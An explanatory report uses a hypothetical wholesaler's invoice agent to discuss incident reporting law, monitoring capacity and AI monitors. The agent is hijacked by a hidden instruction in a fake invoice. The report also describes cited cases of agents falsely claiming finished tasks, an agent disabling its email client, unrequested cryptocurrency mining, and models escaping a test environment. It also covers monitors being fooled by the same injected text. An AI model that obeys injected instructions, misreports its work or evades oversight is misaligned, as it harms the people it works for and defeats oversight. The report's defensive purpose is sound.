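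Someone also has to remove the fake invoice from the inbox and search for others like it. If IT restarts the agent with the invoice still there, the agent may read it again and repeat the fraud.

If the company stops the agent, people in accounts will have to process the invoices by hand, so it matters who may decide to stop it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A technician might see the problem and be able to withdraw the agent's access, but lack the authority to do so until the finance director returns from holiday.

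### Finding out what happened

Before changing the agent, IT should save the invoice, the logs, the harness settings, the permissions and a copy of the weights. Running the model in-house makes this easier. The provider of a hosted model may have deleted the prompts or retired the version that failed, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that another organisation may control the logs an investigator needs. The wholesaler can keep everything, including the exact model, if it was already logging.

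Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping organisational records too, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. The wholesaler's agent was allowed to edit bank details because someone in accounts was tired of entering them. The decision to allow this helped cause the loss, but it would not appear in a log of the agent's actions.

The staff should not rely on the agent's own explanation, because a language model can give a fluent account of why it made a payment even when that account is false. Jenkins and colleagues warn that people are too ready to believe a confident narrative. The logs are better evidence because the harness recorded them as the events happened.

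IT can then compare the fine-tuned model with the developer's original, as an expert in a lawsuit would, by running the fake invoice through each 200 times with the real tools disconnected. Suppose the original follows the hidden instruction 6 times and the fine-tuned version 31 times. That would mean the developer's model already had the weakness and the wholesaler's training probably made it worse. The developer would want to know this, and could not have found out about the fine-tuned version without the wholesaler.

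### Repairing a model that nobody will patch

When a flaw is found in the model's weights, the wholesaler has to restrict the model, retrain it or replace it, because the developer cannot install a better version on the wholesaler's machines. A vendor of ordinary software can correct the faulty code and send out an update. A flaw in a model's weights is rarely in one place that a programmer could correct, because the model's behaviour depends on the combined effect of billions of numbers.

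Restricting the model is the quickest fix. The wholesaler can remove the agent's permission to edit bank details in a few minutes, though people will again have to do some of the work. It can then add the missing payment check.

Retraining takes longer, and it is hard to know whether it has worked. The wholesaler could fine-tune the model on example invoices to teach it to ignore hidden instructions, and then test it. If the model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that the failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 1%. At that rate, each malicious invoice would still carry an expected loss of up to 1,800 euros. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the wholesaler would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a criminal could write an instruction unlike any in the tests.

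Replacing the model can take weeks of engineering, according to Marshall's survey, and the new model will have its own weaknesses. Replacement makes most sense if the developer has published a version that does better on the same tests, or if a competitor's model does.

So the wholesaler should restrict the agent on the first day, whatever it decides later. Jenkins and colleagues think researchers have yet to settle when the duty to repair should pass from one organisation in a supply chain to another. But when the agent runs on the wholesaler's own machines, the wholesaler in practice has nobody to pass that duty to.

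### Which laws require a report

Several laws require organisations to report incidents, but most apply to other kinds of organisations or AI systems.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline after learning of it | Does it cover the invoice fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
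| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No |
| GDPR | Organisation that decides how to use the personal data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes, for the leaked data |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Significant security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Only in some sectors |
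| DORA | Financial firms | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
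| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |

The GDPR matters most here because a criminal now has the suppliers' file, which contains names, contact details and probably the bank details of some sole traders. The wholesaler decided how to use that data, so it has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. It must also tell the people in the file without undue delay if the risk to them is high, as it may well be when a fraudster has their bank details. Aissist, a software vendor, points out that the 72-hour deadline applies regardless of any deadline under the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check the current text.

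Whether NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies to the wholesaler depends on what it sells. The directive covers larger companies that distribute food or chemicals, for example, but not those that distribute furniture. A food wholesaler would have to report the fraud if it caused severe financial loss or considerable damage to others. A loss of 180,000 euros may not be severe for a company with 600 employees, but the leak might count as considerable damage to the suppliers. DORA applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, so it covers the wholesaler's bank but not the wholesaler.

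### How the AI Act treats an agent built for the company's own use

Article 73 covers the recruitment agent but not the payment agent, because only the recruitment agent is high-risk. Suppose the wholesaler discovers in 2028 that the recruitment agent has been rejecting qualified applicants over 55. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Age discrimination in hiring would fit the last category.

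The wholesaler is the agent's provider, but the 15-day reporting deadline may not apply to it. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's edition, Article 73 applies to high-risk systems "placed on the Union market". The Act defines this as supplying a system to others for the first time in the course of business. A company that builds an agent and uses it only in-house has put it into service, which the Act treats separately. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, uses the same wording about the market in its guide to the article.

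The gap matters less than it seems, because the wholesaler is also the deployer. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Since the wholesaler would also be the provider, the first notice would serve no purpose, but it would still have to tell the authorities. It could also have less than 15 days to do so, because the Commission's draft guidance treats "immediately" as 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

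The "provider" in Article 26 is the provider of the AI system. If the wholesaler had bought a finished recruitment agent, it would therefore have to tell the supplier about the discrimination. Because the wholesaler built the agent itself, the rule does not require it to tell the developer of the model inside the agent.

Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it will have no practical effect for recruitment agents until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. From then on, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. IT should therefore save a copy of the failed model and report the incident before retraining.

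The Act's definition covers harm that has happened, not near misses. If someone in human resources had spotted the pattern before the agent rejected anyone, the wholesaler would have had nothing to report, although the same model might have been rejecting applicants elsewhere. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns, but leaving out near misses means the warnings will come later than they could.

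### What developers must report

Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents, and open release does not exempt them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice commit to having processes and staff for this work and to correcting the problems. The Article 55 duty would not apply to the developer of the small model that the wholesaler probably uses.

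California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a critical safety incident means harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. The rule on unauthorised access hardly makes sense for weights that anyone may download. Unlike the EU's definition, the rule on deception covers events that have not yet hurt anyone.

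New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version would have tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. An invoice fraud would not come close to triggering either state's law.

Federal law could override both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order alone cannot cancel a state statute, so developers must comply unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

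### Reporting a flaw to the maker of a component

In the wholesaler's case, the company that finds a flaw needs to tell the organisation that can correct it, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring this. The Act covers "products with digital elements", including software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, even an open-source one, must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component.

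A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions seems to fit the legal definition of a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A model also looks like a component of an agent, though nobody has tested in court whether weights alone count as a component.

The wholesaler falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act because the Act applies to products supplied on the market in the course of business, and the wholesaler has never supplied its agent to anyone. Unlike the AI Act, it does not separately cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A software firm that sells an invoice agent built on Qwen would therefore have to tell Alibaba about the weakness, while a company that built the same agent for itself would not. If the wholesaler started selling its agent to other wholesalers, it would probably become a manufacturer under the Act and have the same duty.

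The reasons for exempting companies that build software for themselves do not apply well to the duty to report a component's flaw. Those reasons are that most in-house programs are of no interest to outsiders and that complying with the full law would be a heavy burden. But a weakness in the model is the same whether or not the wholesaler sells its agent, and reporting it takes far less work than complying with the rest of the law.

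### The wholesaler's timetable

The table below assumes that the wholesaler kept logs and that IT found the leak within two hours of the supplier's call.

| When | What happens | Whom the wholesaler must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:02 to 10:07 | The agent changes the account, pays the criminal and emails out the supplier file | Nobody, because nobody has noticed |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The supplier phones, IT stops the agent and finance calls the bank | The insurer, if the policy requires prompt notice |
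| Tuesday, 11:00 | IT finds the changed account and the outgoing email in the logs | The suppliers, if their contracts require it. The legal deadlines start here |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | IT has saved the evidence and begun testing | The cybersecurity authority, if NIS2 applies |
| Friday, 11:00 | The wholesaler knows roughly whose data leaked | The data protection authority, under the GDPR, and the cybersecurity authority again if NIS2 applies. People at high risk must hear without undue delay |
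| About a month later | The investigation ends | The cybersecurity authority, with a final report, if NIS2 applies |
| No deadline | Tests show that the developer's original model has the same weakness | **Nobody. No reporting law in the table above obliges the wholesaler to tell the developer** |

The legal deadlines start when the wholesaler becomes aware, so they run from Tuesday rather than from the Thursday of the fraud. A company that monitors badly therefore gets more time. If the wholesaler had kept no logs, it would have learned from the supplier that the money was missing, but it might never have found out about the email. In that case the 72 hours would not have started, and the people in the file would not know that a criminal had their details. The regulator could still penalize the wholesaler, because the GDPR also requires adequate security.

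The usual open licences do not require the wholesaler to inform the developer, but a contract could. A company with a commercial licence from Mistral, or one using a managed service, could agree on a contact address and a deadline for reports.

### Incidents that developers could see

The best-documented incidents come from developers' own machines. Alibaba researchers described one in their technical report on ROME, an agent they built on an open-weight Qwen3 model. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in, but found from the training records that the traffic coincided with the agent using tools and running code. Nobody had asked the agent to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks did not require it. The team tightened the limits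 on the agent's environment, added safety examples to its training data and made the incident public in the report.

The alarm came from an ordinary firewall of the kind many companies have, not from a special AI monitor. But the researchers could explain the alarm only because they also had detailed records of what the agent was doing. They could then change the training, which a company that downloads a finished model can do only in part. A firewall would also have been less useful against the invoice fraud, because the agent sent the payment and email through channels it had permission to use.

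Closed models caused a more serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the Commission's AI Office. Herbosch considers it reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

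Alibaba and OpenAI could report what had happened because they were running the models themselves. If the same behaviour had occurred on the wholesaler's machines, neither company would have received an alert.

### Incidents that developers cannot see

A legal duty to report serious incidents therefore achieves little for downloaded weights unless somebody tells the developer about the incidents. The developer may see a similar failure on its own hosted service, read about an accident in the news or hear from a user. The Code of Practice expects signatories to look at outside sources such as media reports and incident databases, and to tell the companies that use their models about any reporting channel they have. These are sensible steps, but a wholesaler that has just lost 180,000 euros to a fraudster is unlikely to make the loss public.

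The duty to investigate and report incidents can even discourage a developer from asking about them. A developer that sets up a good reporting channel will learn of more incidents than a competitor without one, and so will have more to investigate and report. Regulators could remove some of this disadvantage by requiring every developer covered by Article 55 to have a channel.

The authorities may sometimes know more about an incident than the developer. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, but the article does not tell the Commission to inform the model's developer. The developer could still learn indirectly, through another provision, that someone is asking about its model. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain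 that information, and the office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

Companies that want to report a problem voluntarily may not know where to send it. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six of them, Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, described channels for reporting problems. The frameworks of Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and xAI did not mention any, though some of these companies accept reports of security flaws through other programmes. The survey did not cover what the companies do internally. It also left out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Mistral, whose models a company like the wholesaler is especially likely to run.

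Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to trace a model's output back to its source. NVIDIA uses watermarks, which are signals hidden in the output. A watermark can help identify suspicious text or images, but a bank transfer doesn't carry one.

The reporting forms could also hide a shared weakness. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft template identifies an AI system by its EU database number, its serial or batch number and its software version. If forty companies each built a recruitment agent on the same Qwen model, the authorities might receive forty reports about forty different products. A compulsory field for the base model and its version would let the authorities see the connection, and would take companies only a minute to fill in.

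The wholesaler could also submit its case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone and includes near misses. That might warn other companies, but the developer would learn of the case only if it read the database. Reporting directly to the developer would be more useful. The report only needs to include the hidden passage, the model version, the main settings and the results of the 200 test runs, with the supplier's name and bank details removed.

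A cautious lawyer might still advise the wholesaler not to send the report. The suppliers whose data leaked could use it as evidence that the wholesaler's fine-tuning had made the model easier to fool, and the wholesaler's only possible benefit would be a better model next year. A rule that let companies report a model's weakness confidentially, and kept the report out of later lawsuits, would remove much of that risk. The suppliers could still obtain the wholesaler's logs and other evidence in the usual way.

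## Whether ordinary companies can monitor agents

The wholesaler learned of the fraud from a supplier's phone call, five days after its agent paid the criminal. Good monitoring could have cut that delay to minutes, but the wholesaler may have nobody who can do it.

### What monitoring takes

The company first needs a complete log of the agent's tool calls. For each call, the harness should record the time, the tool, the input, the result, the model version, and the document the agent had just read.

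An agent's own account of its work is no substitute for monitoring. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing them, often by trying to trick them. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

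The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, so a company should keep its log where the agent cannot change it. Shapira and colleagues show that such failures happen, but not how often. A sensible accounts department would give an agent much less freedom than these agents had.

The company also needs a way to pick out suspicious calls. It can write rules, such as one that flags every payment to an account that changed in the past month. It can compare each action with what is usual, or have a second AI model read the log. A person who knows the business then has to review each flagged call.

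Finally, someone on duty must have the authority to stop the agent, because a log that nobody acts on helps only the later investigation.

### How many alarms one agent produces

Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 400 invoices a day and makes ten tool calls for each, or 4,000 actions a day, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 40 a day.

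Harmful actions average 0.4 a day, and the monitor catches 0.36 of them, so it raises a true alarm about once every three days. It also raises about 40 false alarms a day, because it wrongly flags 1% of the other 4,000 actions. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, the false ones take six hours and 40 minutes a day, which is most of a working day.

Over 250 working days, the agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 of these and misses ten. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the alarms the reviewer looks at is real. The reviewer would be tempted to dismiss alarms without reading them, just as people click through approval steps.

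These rates are illustrative, but the workload depends very little on how common harmful actions are. If they were ten times rarer, the reviewer would still get 40 false alarms a day and about one true alarm a month.

Timing makes the job harder. The wholesaler's agent paid the criminal four minutes after changing the supplier's account, so a reviewer who checked the alarms at the end of the day would be too late. The harness has to hold each flagged action until someone reviews it. About 40 legitimate actions a day would then wait, and those flagged on a Friday evening might wait until Monday.

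Still, the wholesaler could afford a reviewer. If a clerk needs six minutes per invoice, 400 invoices take 40 hours, which is a day's work for five people. The company could assign one of them to review alarms and still save most of the labour. A smaller company whose agent handled 40 invoices a day would have only about four false alarms. But it would pay almost as much to set up the log, choose the rules and find someone who understands the monitor, because those costs hardly depend on the number of invoices. Expertise is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than the reviewer's time, especially for small companies.

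### How narrower permissions change the sum

The wholesaler could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then probably miss more harmful actions. A better way to reduce false alarms is to limit the number of actions that can do damage.

Most of the agent's ten calls per invoice only look something up, such as an order or a delivery note. If the agent cannot send information outside the company, these calls do no direct harm, and the monitor can skip them. If the other two calls per invoice change a record or queue a payment, the monitor has 800 calls a day to check.

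The wholesaler could also remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. The payment system could then release small payments automatically if they match an order and go to an account that has not changed recently. Suppose only 100 actions a day fall outside those limits.

| What the monitor checks | Actions a day | False alarms a day | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 4,000 | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
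| Only actions that change or pay something | 800 | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Only actions outside fixed limits | 100 | 1 | 10 minutes |

In the second row, the monitor catches as many harmful actions as before, because all of them are among the 800. About one alarm in 23 is now real, so the reviewer has more reason to take alarms seriously. In the third row, the monitor misses some harmful actions, but the payment system limits the loss from each one.

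The agent could still make small mistakes within its limits, such as misreading one supplier's discount. Random checks are better than alarms for finding these mistakes. If the mistake affects 5% of invoices and someone checks five random invoices a day, they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one bad invoice within 20 working days. At ten minutes each, the checks take 50 minutes a day, and a clerk can do them without knowing anything about language models.

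### What specialists find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) collects the problems that specialists run into when they monitor AI. The report was written for CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. It is based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, universities, civil society and industry.

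Participants complained that monitoring is costly, particularly for long agent tasks, and that it is hard to hire experts or train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Others did not know what their organisation would do if it found an anomaly.

Specialists also struggle to establish how well an agent normally performs. To measure how often an agent is wrong, a company needs cases with known right answers. Rao and colleagues report that such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. The wholesaler, for example, may not learn the right answer until a supplier complains months later.

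The papers and participants also described logs scattered across many systems. Running the model in-house solves only part of this problem. The wholesaler owns all its logs, but they are split among the harness, the mail server, the supplier database and the payment system. Someone has to match entries from all four to reconstruct the fraud.

Another danger is what participants called the streetlight effect, searching where it is easiest to look. The wholesaler could easily chart how many invoices its agent processes per hour, but the chart would not reveal the fraud, because the agent would still be processing invoices quickly.

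A company with open weights, like the wholesaler, can examine the model's internals, which is an advantage over the customer of a closed model. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires this access. But they also cite an experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The wholesaler doesn't have that data either. A hidden objective is a much more unusual problem than a fake invoice, though, and the wholesaler can do a great deal of useful monitoring without looking inside the model.

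Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among their open questions, along with who should put incidents right. Their report describes the problems specialists raised but doesn't measure how many companies have them. The participants already knew something about monitoring AI. A company that had connected an agent to its payment queue and then ignored it was unlikely to send anyone, so ordinary companies are probably less prepared than the workshops suggest.

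### What British companies already do

The best evidence on what proportion of companies can monitor agents is about cybersecurity in general. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers a random sample of 2,112 British businesses, which answered between August and December 2025. It classes companies with at least 250 employees as large, which would include the wholesaler. Only 155 large companies took part, so their figures are less precise.

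| | All businesses | Medium (50 to 249 employees) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use security monitoring tools or monitor users' activity | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Trained staff in cybersecurity in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Have an outside cybersecurity provider | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Have adopted some AI tools | 21% | 39% | 45% |

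The first row counts a company as monitoring if it has one suitable tool or watches users' activity in any way, so the result is less encouraging than it looks. The usual tools also detect intruders, not misuse of valid permissions. However, someone who already reads security alerts could learn to read an agent's log. Most large companies therefore have a starting point for monitoring agents, but about half of all businesses do not.

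The survey also found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. A 600-person company is probably more likely to have such practices, because most British businesses are tiny and the group includes companies that had not yet started using AI. The question covered AI of every kind, so a policy against pasting customer data into a chatbot would presumably count.

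Wholesalers may be worse placed than other companies of their size. Only 20% of retail and wholesale businesses had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, compared with 31% of all businesses, though many in the sector are small shops. In interviews accompanying the survey, someone at a medium-sized company in this sector said it had bought cyber insurance "mainly because I'm just on my own". Someone at a company of the same size and sector had pointed out that its new customer-management software did not support multi-factor authentication, but lacked the authority to do anything about it, and the company adopted the software anyway.

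A company must also know which agents it has before it can monitor them. Participants in Rao and colleagues' study worried about employees using AI services through personal accounts and devices. An agent that a clerk sets up on an office computer may not appear in any inventory, so no one will read its log.

### What hospitals did with simpler models

Hospitals have used predictive models for much longer than companies have used agents, and a wrong prediction can injure a patient, so hospitals have both the experience and the motive to check their models. A University of Minnesota study, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, examined how many do so. According to the university, the study used 2023 survey responses from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients at high risk after they leave hospital.

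The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of hospitals with such models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Local tests matter because a model that predicts well for one hospital's patients may do badly with another's. Similarly, a model that reads most invoices correctly may misread those from one supplier.

Evaluating a predictive model was easier than monitoring an agent, because the model produces a score and the hospital eventually finds out whether the patient got worse. A hospital could also count as having evaluated a model after testing it once. If almost four in ten hospitals with predictive models had not tested the models' accuracy locally, it would be surprising if most wholesalers were thoroughly monitoring their agents.

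Hospitals that developed their own predictive models tested them more often than hospitals that used a model from their records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a larger group also tested more often. The wholesaler built its own agent too, but this is not very reassuring, because a hospital that can develop a predictive model must have people who understand statistics, while a company can download weights and follow a tutorial without anyone who does.

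The hospitals reported their own behaviour, and the figures are now three years old. Hospitals were testing more of their models by the 2024 survey, but they have also adopted new kinds of AI very quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals were using generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate a year earlier. Richwine, Everson and Nong expect the speed of adoption to make it harder to train staff and set up effective governance.

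None of these figures comes from a firm that sells monitoring, which would benefit from making companies feel unprepared. But neither the British survey nor the 2023 hospital study measured whether anyone reads the log of an agent's actions, so they are only indirect evidence about companies like the wholesaler.

### Whether a duty would create the capacity

People who hold the company responsible reply that companies may lack the staff to monitor agents because nobody has required them to have any. They expect that a company that has to monitor its agent will find the staff, just as companies found accountants when they had to file accounts.

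The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme offers a test of this argument. A company earns the certificate by putting basic technical controls in place in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. The scheme is voluntary for most companies, but customers and insurers increasingly ask for it. According to DSIT and the Home Office, the share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold the certificate rose from 10% to 26% in a year, and the share that held it themselves rose from 21% to 35%. One interviewee at a small business was looking into it "purely because clients are asking for it". Another, at a charity, said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it.

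So companies respond when someone they depend on makes a demand, but it is less clear how much new capacity the demand created. About 70% of large businesses already reported having controls in all five areas, twice the share that held the certificate, so many companies may have earned new certificates for what they were already doing.

The figures for small businesses are more worrying. The share with the certificate rose from 5% to 12%, but in the same year the share that had assessed their cybersecurity risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. The companies that gained the certificate may not be the ones that dropped the other work, so the certificate did not necessarily displace that work. But small businesses as a whole were not taking more care, even though more of them had the certificate.

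Technical obstacles can also keep a company from meeting a requirement. One large manufacturer explained that its machines depend on old software that would not meet the standard. A wholesaler with an old payment system might be unable to hold a flagged payment for review, even if it were clearly required to.

Cyber Essentials also has the advantage of a short list of things to do, which agent monitoring lacks. A company can check whether it installs updates on time. A general duty to "monitor the agent" would be much harder to check, and Rao and colleagues found no trusted standard for what to measure or how. Many companies would probably buy a monitoring dashboard and consider the duty met.

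A narrower duty would work better. A company could be required to log every tool call, name the person who reviews alarms, give that person the authority to stop the agent, and test the stop button every month. The wholesaler could do all of this with its current staff, and an insurer or a large customer could check compliance in an afternoon. These steps would not guarantee that the reviewer recognised a clever fraud, so the company would still need training, an outside firm or better tools.

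### Whether AI monitors can close the gap

The most promising tool is another AI model, which can read every entry in the log without the boredom a human reviewer would feel. At two seconds per action, checking all 4,000 would take a little over two hours of computing time a day. The wholesaler could run the model on its existing hardware, so no supplier data would leave the building.

The large AI providers already work this way. Sidhu and colleagues describe layered systems in which fast filters screen everything, slower models re-examine what the filters flag, and other monitors periodically check the stored logs. People still have to review the remaining alarms, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the number of alarms will become harder as these systems grow.

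A second layer would help the wholesaler. If a slower model re-examined every alarm, correctly dismissing 95% of the 40 daily false ones and keeping 90% of the true ones, the reviewer would have only two false alarms a day, which take 20 minutes to check. The two layers together would catch 81% of harmful actions, down from 90% with one layer, so in a year with 100 harmful actions they would miss 19 instead of ten. For most companies this is still worthwhile, because a reviewer will probably read two alarms a day but may not read all 40.

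This calculation assumes that the second model will usually keep a true alarm even when the hidden text has misled the agent. That may be too optimistic if both are copies of the same model, because the text that led the agent to change a bank account could also lead the monitor to treat the change as legitimate. The wholesaler should therefore use a different model as the monitor, and could show it the agent's actions without the invoice. This would keep the criminal's text away from the monitor, but would also give it less information about why the agent acted as it did.

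Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a model may behave well only when it is being watched. That concern matters more to a developer testing a powerful new model than to the wholesaler, whose agent was obeying a criminal and did not try to hide the payment. The wholesaler could have seen the fraud in a log of the agent's actions, whatever the model's reasoning looked like.

Even a very good monitor can't catch problems in an agent that nobody has connected to it. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own internal agents, so even a company with great expertise may not be monitoring everything. The wholesaler has far fewer agents to track, which makes complete coverage easier, but it also has fewer people who would notice if one were left out.

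An ordinary company can test how well its monitor works without understanding the model inside it. Each month, someone in finance could send the agent 20 fake invoices with hidden instructions to pay an account the company owns. If the monitor catches all 20, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 14% of attacks of that kind. After a year, or 240 tests, without a miss, the figure falls to a little over 1%. The tests would also show whether the reviewer answers the alarm and how long it takes to stop the agent. If three of the 20 get through, the company can immediately remove the agent's permission to edit bank details.
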